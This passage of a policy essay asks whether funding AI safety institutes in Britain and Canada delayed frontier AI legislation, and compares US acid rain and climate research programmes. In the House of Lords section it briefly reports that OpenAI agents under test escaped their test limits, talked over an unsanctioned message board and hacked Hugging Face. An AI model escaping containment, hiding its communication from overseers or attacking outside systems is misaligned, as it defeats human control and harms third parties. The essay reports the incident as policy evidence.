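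CAISSI's work may still produce what binding rules would need. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISSI's draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra help an AI model gives to someone attempting a task. For dangerous tasks, this is close to the marginal risk that Bommasani and colleagues wanted researchers to measure. CAISSI has also published practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of models. A future Congress could make either document binding, and neither depends on understanding what happens inside a model.

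## Britain and Canada: research institutes and postponed AI bills

Britain is a better test of the substitution claim than the United States because its government had promised the rule it later dropped. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It then won a large majority, so it had the votes to pass a bill. A public research institute in Britain was already testing those companies' models, and it kept growing while the bill was delayed. Canada went through a similar sequence with a much smaller institute, which makes it a useful comparison.

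### How the British bill slipped

The King told Parliament in July 2024 that the new government would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but the list of bills published that day included none that would do so. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a bill for 2025 that would turn the companies' voluntary agreements on testing into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers. The Guardian later reported that ministers had at first planned a short bill requiring companies to hand over their models to the institute, which would supply the technical skills.

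In January 2025 the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Most concern growth through more public computing power, zones where data centres can be built faster, and wider use of AI in public services. Clifford also recommended continued support for the institute, more AI expertise for existing regulators, and annual reports from those regulators on how they had helped innovation. He did not rule out a law for frontier developers.

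By then the bill was already late, since ministers had meant to publish it before Christmas. In February 2025 three Labour sources told the Guardian that it would not reach Parliament before the summer. Ministers wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the bill was delayed by at least another year. Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that would also address the dispute over AI developers' use of writers', musicians' and publishers' work for training. Liz Kendall replaced him in September.

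The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill, but it included a regulating for growth bill, which would let companies test new products under supervision in "sandboxes" where some of the usual rules are relaxed. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones warned that, according to the government's briefing notes, a successful trial could lead to the permanent removal of the relaxed rule.

Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a new reason for waiting. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence anyway. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing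 a bill". John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil suit from the owners but is not forbidden to train.

A larger gap in Narayan's argument is that the models that worry British officials come from abroad, and British copyright law does little about training outside the country. When the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

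On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected any law on frontier AI, including a duty to submit models for independent testing. That duty was the core of the short bill ministers had planned two years earlier.

### The institute, its money and its grants

The AI Security Institute opened in 2023 under the Conservatives as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It has put its budget at £66 million a year. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that it employed more than 100 technical specialists. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget added £500 million for purposes including cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Nobody has published the institute's share of that money.

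The institute spends much of its effort on testing, but it also runs its own interpretability research and funds work elsewhere. In 2024 it announced £8.5 million for research on how society can withstand AI failures, and in 2025 it announced a £5 million fund for work on safeguards and control. Its largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 new backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had helped raise the total to £27 million, and the first 60 projects had won funding. Interpretability is one of many subjects the project covers, along with cryptography, economics and the theory of computation.

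So interpretability is a modest part of the research Britain pays for. If research is displacing law there, testing finished models accounts for most of that research.

The Alignment Project's backers also include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and ARIA, a public agency for speculative research. Companies that a British law would bind are therefore helping to pay for government-run research. That arrangement drew little attention until Clifford, who chairs ARIA, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and proposed to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. The appointment came more than a year after Clifford's action plan, so it is poor evidence of his motives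 in writing the plan.

### What the institute can and cannot compel

The institute can ask a company for a model, test what it receives, publish the results and advise ministers. It cannot require a company to hand over a model, report an accident, fix a fault or delay a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, says the institute "is not a regulator". The MPs add that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

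Cooperation has still achieved a good deal. By June 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, and the government says Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards because of the institute's findings. The institute was also the only government body outside the United States in the small group that Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills.

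That access proved fragile within months. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model in September 2026. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Two weeks later, there were reports that the institute would not get the next models from OpenAI or Anthropic (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

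On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the institute would keep its access, following talks with the companies and the US government. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) describes the interruption as a White House hold. If so, a foreign government could suspend Britain's main source of knowledge about frontier AI, and British ministers had to negotiate because they had no legal power to respond.

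Parliament has even less leverage. In November the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic about passages removed from a report by METR, an independent evaluator that had studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, declined in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* to supply the passages because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

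### The case for waiting, and the Lords' reply

Ministers had to defend the missing bill in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the junior minister Baroness Lloyd argued that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use because AI is a general-purpose technology. She argued that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and legal services, know their fields and can judge what AI does there better than a new body could, and that the Online Safety Act and data protection law already cover some uses. In January the government had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI.

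This is a good argument against a single regulator for every use of AI. Lord Holmes, who opened the debate, came close to proposing one, but Labour had promised only a set of duties for a few developers. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, said that the government had dropped that promise for a weaker approach and that models such as Mythos posed risks that arise during development. The Conservative peer Lord Harper pressed Lloyd to explain the change, and she repeated the case for regulating at the point of use.

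That approach can miss incidents that happen during testing. In July, according to Onwurah's letter, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Because the agents were still being tested, no bank or hospital was using them, so no regulator of those sectors could have stepped in beforehand.

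Holmes raised a different gap, in fields that have no competent regulator. His example was young people who don't know that software rejected their job applications. Other peers objected to the pace rather than the principle. Baroness Harding wanted a commission like the one in the 1980s that prepared the ground for British embryology law, and thought doing nothing would lead to calls for a ban, as it had with social media.

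Both sides cited the institute. Lord Young, who opposed a new regulator, said that Anthropic's decision to send Mythos for evaluation showed that AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. This is an example of the substitution claim, since he cited voluntary testing as a reason not to regulate. Three months later Anthropic withheld the next version. Lord Tarassenko drew the opposite conclusion from the same test. He feared that a future government could close the institute overnight, and had drafted a bill to make it a permanent statutory body that would advise on whether Britain should ban particular systems.

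By December ministers had a different argument. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, says Reynolds worried that no single country could control the technology and that a British law might make Britain lose access to the most advanced models. He said that having rules but no companies left to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator would make the institute lose its early access to American models.

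Ministers' fear that a law would lead developers to withdraw access is reasonable, since companies have delayed products in places whose rules they disliked. The fear is especially reasonable for the institute, because developers earn no revenue from early access and would lose little by ending it. But the institute nearly lost its access in September without any such law, which weakens the argument because the voluntary system carries the same risk.

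Byrne responds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A developer would then have to choose between accepting a test and giving up the whole British market. Lord Black had offered some evidence in June that this works. After the competition regulator imposed binding conduct requirements on Google's search business, Google stayed in Britain and announced that publishers worldwide would get more control over how it used their work. Getting developers to submit frontier models for testing is harder, because handing over an unreleased model exposes more of a company's secrets and the White House may object.

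### Whether the findings have led anyone towards a law

On 30 November 2026, at Prime Minister Andy Burnham's request, the AI Security Institute published a letter to him from its directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Within days, the institute also reported that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor.

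In the letter, Burnham argued for international rules. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. Under two of his four proposed guardrails, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how they manage risk. Both resemble the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. A British law could require either of them from companies that sell in Britain, but Reynolds ruled out such a law six days after Burnham spoke.

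The MPs on the business committee did ask for legislation. They identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require incident reports or stop a release. They argued that the institute has the expertise to judge a model but no legal power to insist on seeing it. This supports the precursor claim, because a duty to submit models for testing is easier to write when a competent tester exists. So far, however, the institute's expertise has helped support only a recommendation for legislation.

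The closest thing to a rule is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Narayan said in October that he was considering how the regime could deal with near misses and with AI systems that escape human control. The Cabinet Office's press release from the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), quotes him promising to "legislate wherever necessary". However, he only asked developers not to release systems they could not control, and did not require it.

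The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as wide discretion for the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Smith is right, ministers were asking for much of the power that Reynolds rejected seven weeks later. On either reading, the details depend on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

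### Canada's lapsed act

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm, keep records and notify a minister of serious harm. Fines could have reached 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The act left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics complained that officials had drafted it with little public consultation. The government proposed long amendments in late 2023. A committee was still reviewing them when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and Parliament's session ended, so the bill lapsed.

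The Canadian AI Safety Institute had opened two months earlier with C$50 million over five years, or about a twelfth of the British institute's budget each year. It funds research through the organisation CIFAR and joined Britain's Alignment Project as a partner. The act had already been in Parliament for more than two years when the institute opened, so the institute cannot have caused that delay.

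Mark Carney's government chose not to revive the act. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in June 2025 that the country would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and concentrate on the economic benefits. He left room for lighter rules, particularly on privacy. He gave growth as his reason and did not say that Canada should wait for its scientists' research before regulating.

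### What else could explain the delays

American pressure and fear of losing investment are the best-supported explanations for the delays. Labour sources gave both as reasons for the first British delay when it happened, before the institute's access was in doubt. The two are hard to separate because the companies and most of the money are American. Canada faced the same pressure. In June 2025 it dropped a tax on large technology companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

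The copyright dispute explains the second British delay. A narrow bill on a few developers might have passed quickly, but Kyle tied it to that dispute, which ministers had been unable to settle. Changes of minister explain less, because the bill had been delayed twice before Kyle left, and a new prime minister with a strong interest in AI safety has not brought it back. Neglect may also have contributed. Kendall (2026), who had been the minister responsible, wrote in *Prepare or decline* that AI had not so far been a top priority for the government.

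None of these explanations depends on the institute, and Canada's act failed even though Canada had no sizeable institute. Funding research is therefore unlikely to have caused Britain to postpone its bill in 2025. The institute has mattered more since then. Ministers can cite its testing when asked how they are protecting the public, and their officials now reportedly treat its access to models as something a law would put at risk. Because the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines, the government has a reason not to offend them. A statutory right to test models would remove that reason, so the lack of one is stronger evidence for the substitution claim than the size of the institute's budget.

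## Acid rain and climate change: two US research programmes with different outcomes

The British and Canadian AI institutes are too young to show what happens when a government funds research for a decade while regulation is debated, but US air pollution policy has two older examples. In 1980 Congress ordered ten years of research into acid rain, and on 15 November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that required power plants to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions roughly in half. The next day he signed the Global Change Research Act, which set up a research programme on climate change, but thirty-six years later Congress has still not limited carbon dioxide emissions.

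### Research as the answer to a stalemate

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mainly from coal-burning power plants and vehicles, turn into acids in the atmosphere. These fall in rain, snow or dry particles, sometimes hundreds of miles from the source. By the late 1970s scientists suspected that old power plants in the Midwest were helping to kill fish in the lakes of New York, New England and eastern Canada. The Midwest would therefore pay most of the cost of any controls, while the Northeast would get most of the benefit.

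The Acid Precipitation Act of 1980 created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which several federal agencies ran jointly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was the largest funder. NAPAP had ten years to study the causes and effects of acid rain and recommend ways to reduce the harm. The act set no limit on emissions and did not require Congress or the president to respond to the recommendations.

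That same summer the United States agreed to negotiate a treaty with Canada on air pollution that crossed the border. The talks broke down in 1982, largely over science, according to *Acid Deposition*, a case study by Riordan, an EPA scientist who took part in them and managed some of NAPAP's research. Both countries' scientists agreed that sulphur from the air had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about a hundred Canadian ones. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate from these lakes to all the others. The Americans refused because researchers had concentrated on known trouble spots, some near smelters, and because soil and rock vary over short distances.

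The Canadians also wanted to conclude that most lakes would be safe if no more than 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare fell in rain and snow each year. They had found acid lakes where more than 25 to 35 kilograms fell, and none where less than 20 fell. The Americans replied that some Scandinavian lakes were acid at 10 kilograms, and preferred to estimate how many lakes would turn acid at each of several levels. Their approach was probably more accurate, but a treaty needs a limit, and somebody would still have had to decide how many acid lakes to accept. Riordan argues that scientists cannot make that decision for a society, however much they learn about lakes.

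Congress was also deadlocked. Members from New England, New York, Minnesota and Wisconsin wanted power plants to cut their emissions. President Reagan and members from several Midwestern states with high-sulphur coal opposed the cuts. The opponents said that controls might cost $4 billion a year for up to 20 years. They wanted to do more research and see what benefits a 27 percent fall in emissions between 1974 and 1980 had brought before deciding.

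Supporters of controls agreed to back research instead, on three conditions that Riordan sets out. Opponents had to show why each gap in knowledge mattered to policy. NAPAP had to have a reasonable chance of greatly reducing the uncertainty within five to ten years. The research had to be affordable, and the government had to fund it.

This is strong evidence that research took the place of a rule for a time, because both sides treated research as the alternative to one. The conditions were sensible, since they stopped opponents from citing any gap that came to mind. But they omitted the most important requirement, that opponents say what finding would persuade them to vote for controls. Without that commitment, NAPAP could answer every question on the list without ending the stalemate.

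Reagan's budget for 1985 proposed doubling funding for acid rain research, from $27.6 million in 1984 to $55.5 million, but included no pollution controls, as the BioScience article *More of the same on acid rain* pointed out. Much of the increase paid for a survey of lakes and streams, field studies of forests and soils, and a computer model of how pollution travels. The lake survey answered the objection the US had raised in its talks with Canada, because its designers drew a statistical sample instead of returning to known trouble spots.

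Drew Lewis, Reagan's special envoy on acid rain, recommended in January 1986 that government and industry spend $5 billion over five years on cleaner ways to burn coal. "We can't keep studying this thing to death," he said, according to Time's *Acid Rain Calling for a $5 Billion Remedy*. Reagan at first promised only to consider the report, but in March 1987 he agreed to seek the government's half of the money (Reagan Library, 1987). The money would subsidize new technology, but no power plant was required to use it.

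### The 1987 audit

Six years into the programme, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) reported in *Acid Rain* (1987) that the agencies had spent about $303 million on it since fiscal year 1982, including about $86 million in fiscal year 1987. The usual figure for the whole decade is about $570 million, which fits GAO's count, since three more years at the 1987 rate would have brought the total to about $560 million.

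NAPAP had planned to publish assessments of its findings in 1985, 1987 and 1989. It spent $6.7 million developing them up to 1985 but had released none by February 1987, because a new director of research was rewriting the first. The annual reports that the law required came out 6 to 13 months late and contained no policy recommendations. Officials said the science was still too uncertain to support any.

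The law also required NAPAP to study the economic effects of acid rain, but the programme had cut back that work since 1985 because officials thought scientific research was more important. GAO recommended that NAPAP do enough economic research to show Congress the benefits and costs of its options.

The auditors attributed the delays to a shortage of staff, the difficulty of getting agencies to agree, and the number of reviews each document had to pass. These are ordinary problems for a programme run by several agencies, and they don't suggest that officials were stalling. The delays were still convenient for opponents of controls, because as long as officials would make no recommendation until the science was firmer, legislators could vote against a bill without going against the programme's advice.

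The lack of economic research probably mattered most. Congress was arguing about costs at least as much as about damage to lakes, and legislators could not learn from a decade of ecological research how to cut emissions cheaply or how to divide the cost.

### Did the research produce the 1990 law?

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from the 1980 level of about 26 million. From 1995 the law limited emissions from the 263 dirtiest generating units, and from 2000 it capped nearly all coal-fired plants at a combined 8.95 million tons a year.

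In a report to Congress, NAPAP (1998) said that its work in the 1980s had provided "a significant part of the scientific knowledge base" for the law. NAPAP was not a neutral judge of its own value, but the claim is plausible. Its researchers had measured emissions, mapped acid deposition and counted acid lakes, and anyone drafting a law on acid rain would have used such information.

Congress had chosen the approximate size of the emissions cut before drafts of NAPAP's main scientific reports were ready. In November 1989, ten months before NAPAP's final assessment was due, Congress was already considering several bills to cut emissions by at least 10 million tons. NAPAP had built an advanced computer model to predict how a given cut would change acid deposition, but the model's formal evaluation had slipped to 1992. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1989) advised that Congress "need not wait" for the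 model before setting the first round of cuts, because older models were good enough for reductions of that size. NAPAP's main scientific reports came out in 1991, after Bush had signed the law, though legislators could have consulted the drafts earlier.

Congress set the cap "in a somewhat ad hoc manner", according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012), a review of the law's first twenty years. It did not derive the figure of 10 million tons from what lakes could tolerate. This weakens the precursor claim. The law did rely on a measurement, but a simpler one than the programme had spent the decade pursuing. Each power plant had to monitor continuously what came out of its chimney, so an inspector could check compliance without knowing which lake the plant's sulphur would reach.

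#### The research director's objection

The man who had directed the research criticised the acid rain bills, which suggests that the research did not produce the law. J. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist and former vice president at the timber company Weyerhaeuser, became NAPAP's director of research in 1985. By the winter of 1990 he had left, and in *Acid Rain*, an article for a Cato Institute magazine, he called the bills before Congress a "crash effort" against a modest problem.

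Kulp had a good deal of evidence. Experiments had found no harm to crops, even at ten times the acidity of rain in the eastern states. Surveys had found no regional forest decline that natural causes could not explain, except in red spruce on some high mountains. In New York's Adirondack mountains, the worst-affected area, about 10 percent of the fishable lake area was too acidic for many fish. Kulp did not expect the damage to worsen for 50 years at current emissions.

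He then compared costs and benefits. Restoring every fishless acid lake in the Adirondacks would be worth $1 million to $13 million to anglers, and the estimate for the whole country was no more than about $100 million. The Bush bill would cost $4 billion to $7 billion a year. Kulp proposed instead to tighten the standard for new plants and make old ones meet a weaker standard or close at about 40 years old. He thought this would eventually cut emissions further than the bill, at almost no net cost, because owners would adopt cleaner technology as they replaced worn-out equipment.

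Later estimates reversed his conclusion. Chan and colleagues put the benefits at about $50 billion a year by 2010 and the costs at about half a billion. Almost all of the benefit came from improved health, which Congress had not been trying to achieve. Sulphur dioxide forms fine particles in the air that damage people's lungs and hearts, so cutting it prevented many early deaths. Kulp had looked at health and noted that researchers had done little work on acidic particles, but he thought the available data suggested no very significant effect. A Harvard study that did much to link fine particles with early death came out in 1993.

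Kulp can't fairly be blamed for missing evidence that did not yet exist, but the mistake matters because it shows how a research programme can overlook the same things as the dispute that created it. Legislators had argued about lakes and forests, so NAPAP spent most of its money studying them. It answered many of those questions well, but someone relying only on its answers might reasonably have voted against a law that turned out to be worth about a hundred times its cost.

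#### Politics and emissions trading

If the science didn't decide the outcome, a change of political leaders explains much of it. Members of Congress introduced acid rain bills every year of the 1980s, but none passed. Reagan wanted more research, and the regions could not agree on who should pay. Bush had campaigned as an environmentalist, and in 1989 his administration became the first to send Congress its own acid rain bill. That January, George Mitchell of Maine, a long-standing advocate of acid rain controls, had replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

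The bill also contained a new way to share the cost, called emissions trading. Older air pollution rules usually set the same limit for every plant of a given type or required owners to install particular equipment. Under emissions trading, the government gives each plant allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions. A plant that emits less than its share can sell its spare allowances, and a plant that emits more has to buy some.

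Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons and receive allowances for 75. One can cut its emissions for $200 a ton, the other for $600. If a uniform rule made each plant cut 25 tons, the total cost would be $20,000. With trading, the first plant can cut 50 tons for $10,000 and sell its 25 spare allowances to the second, perhaps at $400 each. Emissions fall by the same 50 tons at half the total cost, and each owner saves $5,000.

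Studies of the real programme found savings of 15 to 90 percent, depending on which alternative the researchers compared it with. Trading also gave legislators allowances to bargain with. Most were free, and members of Congress fought to get more for plants in their districts. Because the national cap was fixed, legislators could offer a wavering colleague extra allowances without weakening the law. According to Chan and colleagues, free allowances were critical to winning over Midwestern power companies and their representatives, or at least to keeping them from blocking the bill.

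Economists outside the acid rain programme had developed the theory of emissions trading, and a consulting firm working for the EPA produced most of the cost projections. The programme had cut its own economic research and contributed to neither. The research most useful for passing the law was therefore about the policy rather than the damage from acid rain. Policy research may also be the most useful kind for regulating AI, but governments spend much less on studying what a reporting or testing duty would cost than on interpretability.

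#### What the delay cost

Reagan and the coal states would have resisted a bill imposing controls in 1983 even without NAPAP. But the programme made refusal more respectable, because it was hard to accuse a president of ignoring the problem while he was doubling the research budget.

About four days of the law's estimated benefits in 2010 would equal the whole ten-year research budget. If earlier controls had produced even a tenth of those annual benefits in the 1980s, each year of delay cost about $5 billion. The one-tenth figure is a guess, but it suggests that the delay cost far more than the research.

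Waiting also made the eventual law cheaper, though not because of anything NAPAP discovered. A law passed in 1982 would probably have used uniform limits or compulsory equipment. During the 1980s, newly deregulated railways cut the price of hauling low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana, and many plants later complied by switching to it. In 1990, the EPA estimated the programme's cost at $6.1 billion. By 1998, two outside estimates were $1.7 billion and $1.1 billion.

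### Research after the rule

When Congress legislated on acid rain in the 1990 amendments, it also renewed NAPAP and required it to report every two years. Every four years, NAPAP also had to assess what the controls cost and achieved, and how far acid deposition would have to fall to prevent ecological harm. It published its first full evaluation in 1998, using data from 1995, the first year of the controls, and concluded that the benefits could far outweigh the costs.

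This is close to adopting a rule and continuing the research, the option that did best in the earlier worked example. That result depended on the legislature acting on what it learned, which Congress did not do. By the late 1990s officials knew that the health effects of fine particles justified deeper cuts. President George W. Bush proposed a lower cap in 2002, but Congress did not pass it. His administration tried to lower the cap by regulation in 2005, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that EPA could not restrict the 1990 allowances in the way it had planned. Later rules did not use those allowances, whose price fell almost to zero.

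The law required NAPAP to evaluate the cap but did not require anyone to revise it. If it had also required EPA to reset the cap after each evaluation or explain why it had not, each evaluation would have led to a decision about the cap.

### Climate research without a limit

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires federal agencies to coordinate their climate research and send the president and Congress an assessment at least every four years. Unlike NAPAP's founding law, it has no end date. In 2007 a federal court in California enforced the reporting requirement by ordering the government to produce an overdue assessment. But the Act doesn't require anyone to limit emissions, whatever an assessment finds.

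During his 2000 campaign, George W. Bush promised to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. He withdrew the promise in March 2001, citing the likely effect on electricity prices and the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". In June he said that the country had spent $18 billion on climate research since 1990, and announced a new research initiative. In February 2002 he set a voluntary goal of reducing emissions per dollar of economic output by 18 percent in ten years. In the same speech he announced a plan for a lower sulphur dioxide cap, so he did not oppose all binding limits on pollution.

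This fits the substitution claim well, because a president dropped a promised rule, cited gaps in the science as one reason, and offered research. But he also cited cost, and the rule had poor prospects in Congress. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Offering research may have made the promise easier to break, but it is hard to argue that a carbon dioxide law would have passed otherwise.

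Congress came closest to limiting carbon dioxide in 2009, when the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap greenhouse gases. The Senate never voted on it. By then few of the bill's opponents were asking for more research. Some doubted that humans were changing the climate, but Chan and colleagues think a larger group worried about the cost and about whether China, India and other large economies would act. Congress has still never limited carbon dioxide, though in 2020 it ordered a reduction in hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate.

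### How an older law turned findings into a duty

The climate research led to binding rules by another route. The Clean Air Act, the main American air pollution law, requires EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles that cause or contribute to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Once the head of EPA finds that a pollutant meets this test, the agency must regulate it, even if Congress has passed nothing about that pollutant.

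In 1999 a group of environmental organisations petitioned EPA to apply the clause to greenhouse gases. The agency refused in 2003, arguing that the act did not cover these gases. It added that even if the act did, regulating them would be unwise while so much remained uncertain and the president preferred research and voluntary measures. Massachusetts and other states sued.

The Supreme Court ruled against EPA in 2007, by five votes to four. It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the act and that EPA could decline to regulate them only for reasons connected with the statute. A general preference for more research was not such a reason. If the science was too uncertain for the agency to judge whether the gases endangered people, it had to say so and defend that position. No one had forced Reagan to defend his call for more research on acid rain in this way.

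EPA published its endangerment finding in December 2009, under President Obama. The law firm Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls the finding the direct result of the court's decision. EPA found that six greenhouse gases endangered public health and welfare and that American vehicles contributed to the problem. It relied heavily on assessments by the federal climate research programme, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the National Research Council. In 2010 it adopted the first greenhouse gas standards for cars, starting with the 2012 model year.

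This case supports the precursor claim better than the acid rain law does. Government-funded scientists supplied the evidence for a finding that legally required a rule. But the research had been available for years before 2007, and it led to a rule only after a court told EPA to answer the question.

### The repeal of 2026

The Trump administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the finding and published a proposed repeal that August, as National Law Review reports. The proposal included an argument that the science did not support the finding. EPA left that argument out of the final rule, which it announced on 12 February 2026. The rule rescinded the finding and repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles.

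EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives mainly legal reasons. EPA now reads "air pollution" in the clause to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes gases that cause harm by warming the whole planet. It also argues that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of such importance. EPA says it still has concerns about the 2009 science, but that its reading of the law makes it "unnecessary and inappropriate" to resolve them.

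EPA also argues that the standards are futile. It estimates that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by about 0.037 °C by 2100, less than the variation in recent temperature measurements. The estimate may be right, but a similar one could be made for almost any single source of emissions in any country. EPA had anticipated this objection in its 2009 finding, where it put American vehicles at 4.3 percent of global emissions and argued that everyone had to contribute because cutting any single source would not solve the problem. The British business secretary's argument that no one country can control AI has the same weakness.

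Health and environmental groups sued within days, and Massachusetts led a coalition of states and local governments that sued in March. On 5 October the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the cases, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. The court also refused to pause the proceedings and asked the parties to propose a schedule for written arguments. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the cases were still pending on 19 November and describes separate lawsuits over EPA's partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants.

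The repeal shows that a rule can be repealed without anyone refuting the research behind it. The administration also cut back the research, and in April 2025 it dismissed the scientists who were writing the next national climate assessment. That does not fit the substitution claim, under which a government that dislikes rules should want to keep the research going. A government that feels secure enough to reject a rule openly may no longer need research as an alternative.

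### Comparing the two

| | Acid rain | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Research law | 1980, for ten years | 1990, with no end date |
| Research spending | About $570 million over the decade | $18 billion from 1990 to 2001 |
| First federal limits | Passed in 1990, in force from 1995 | Adopted in 2010, for 2012 vehicles |
| What produced the limits | A new act of Congress | A court ruling on an existing act |
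| Votes in Congress | House 401 to 25, Senate 89 to 10 | House 219 to 212, no Senate vote |
| Position in late 2026 | The cap remains law | EPA has repealed the vehicle limits |

By 2001, climate research had received about thirty times as much money as NAPAP received in its decade, although much of it paid for satellites. Yet the wait for a limit on greenhouse gas emissions was twice as long. There is evidently no fixed relationship between research funding and regulation, and past a certain point, something other than a lack of knowledge held up climate policy.

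The cost of compliance explains more of the difference. Most of the sulphur came from a few hundred power plants, which could install pollution controls or buy low-sulphur coal. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every use of fossil fuel, and in 1990 there was no similarly cheap substitute. The benefits of the acid rain law also went mostly to Americans, while a country that cuts its carbon dioxide emissions shares the benefit with the whole world.

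Acid rain controls needed no trigger once the president and large majorities in Congress wanted them. Climate policy never had that support, so regulation came through the old clause in the Clean Air Act instead of a new law. The clause led to the adoption of vehicle standards but did not create the political support needed to keep them. The acid rain cap has lasted partly because repealing it would take another act of Congress, whereas EPA could withdraw the vehicle standards by reinterpreting a law written before most legislators had heard of global warming.

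Two cases cannot show how much the research affected either outcome. Without NAPAP, Congress might have acted in 1985 or not at all, and nobody can test which. The cases also differ in cost, in the number of polluters and in who benefits, and any one of these could explain most of the difference in outcomes. Both come from one country and partly from one statute. Both also concern pollutants that an inspector can measure at a chimney or exhaust pipe, whereas AI regulators have no agreed quantity of that kind to cap.

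## Car exhaust: joint industry research, then a rule that forced the technology

Carmakers paid for much of the early American research on exhaust, whereas the federal government paid for the studies of acid rain and climate change. From 1955 the companies pooled their results under an agreement that the Justice Department later challenged as a conspiracy to hold back pollution controls. In 1970 Congress ordered emissions cuts of about 90 percent by the middle of the decade, before anyone knew how to achieve them. The case therefore provides evidence about research controlled by the regulated firms and about a rule set before the technology existed.

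### Pooling the research

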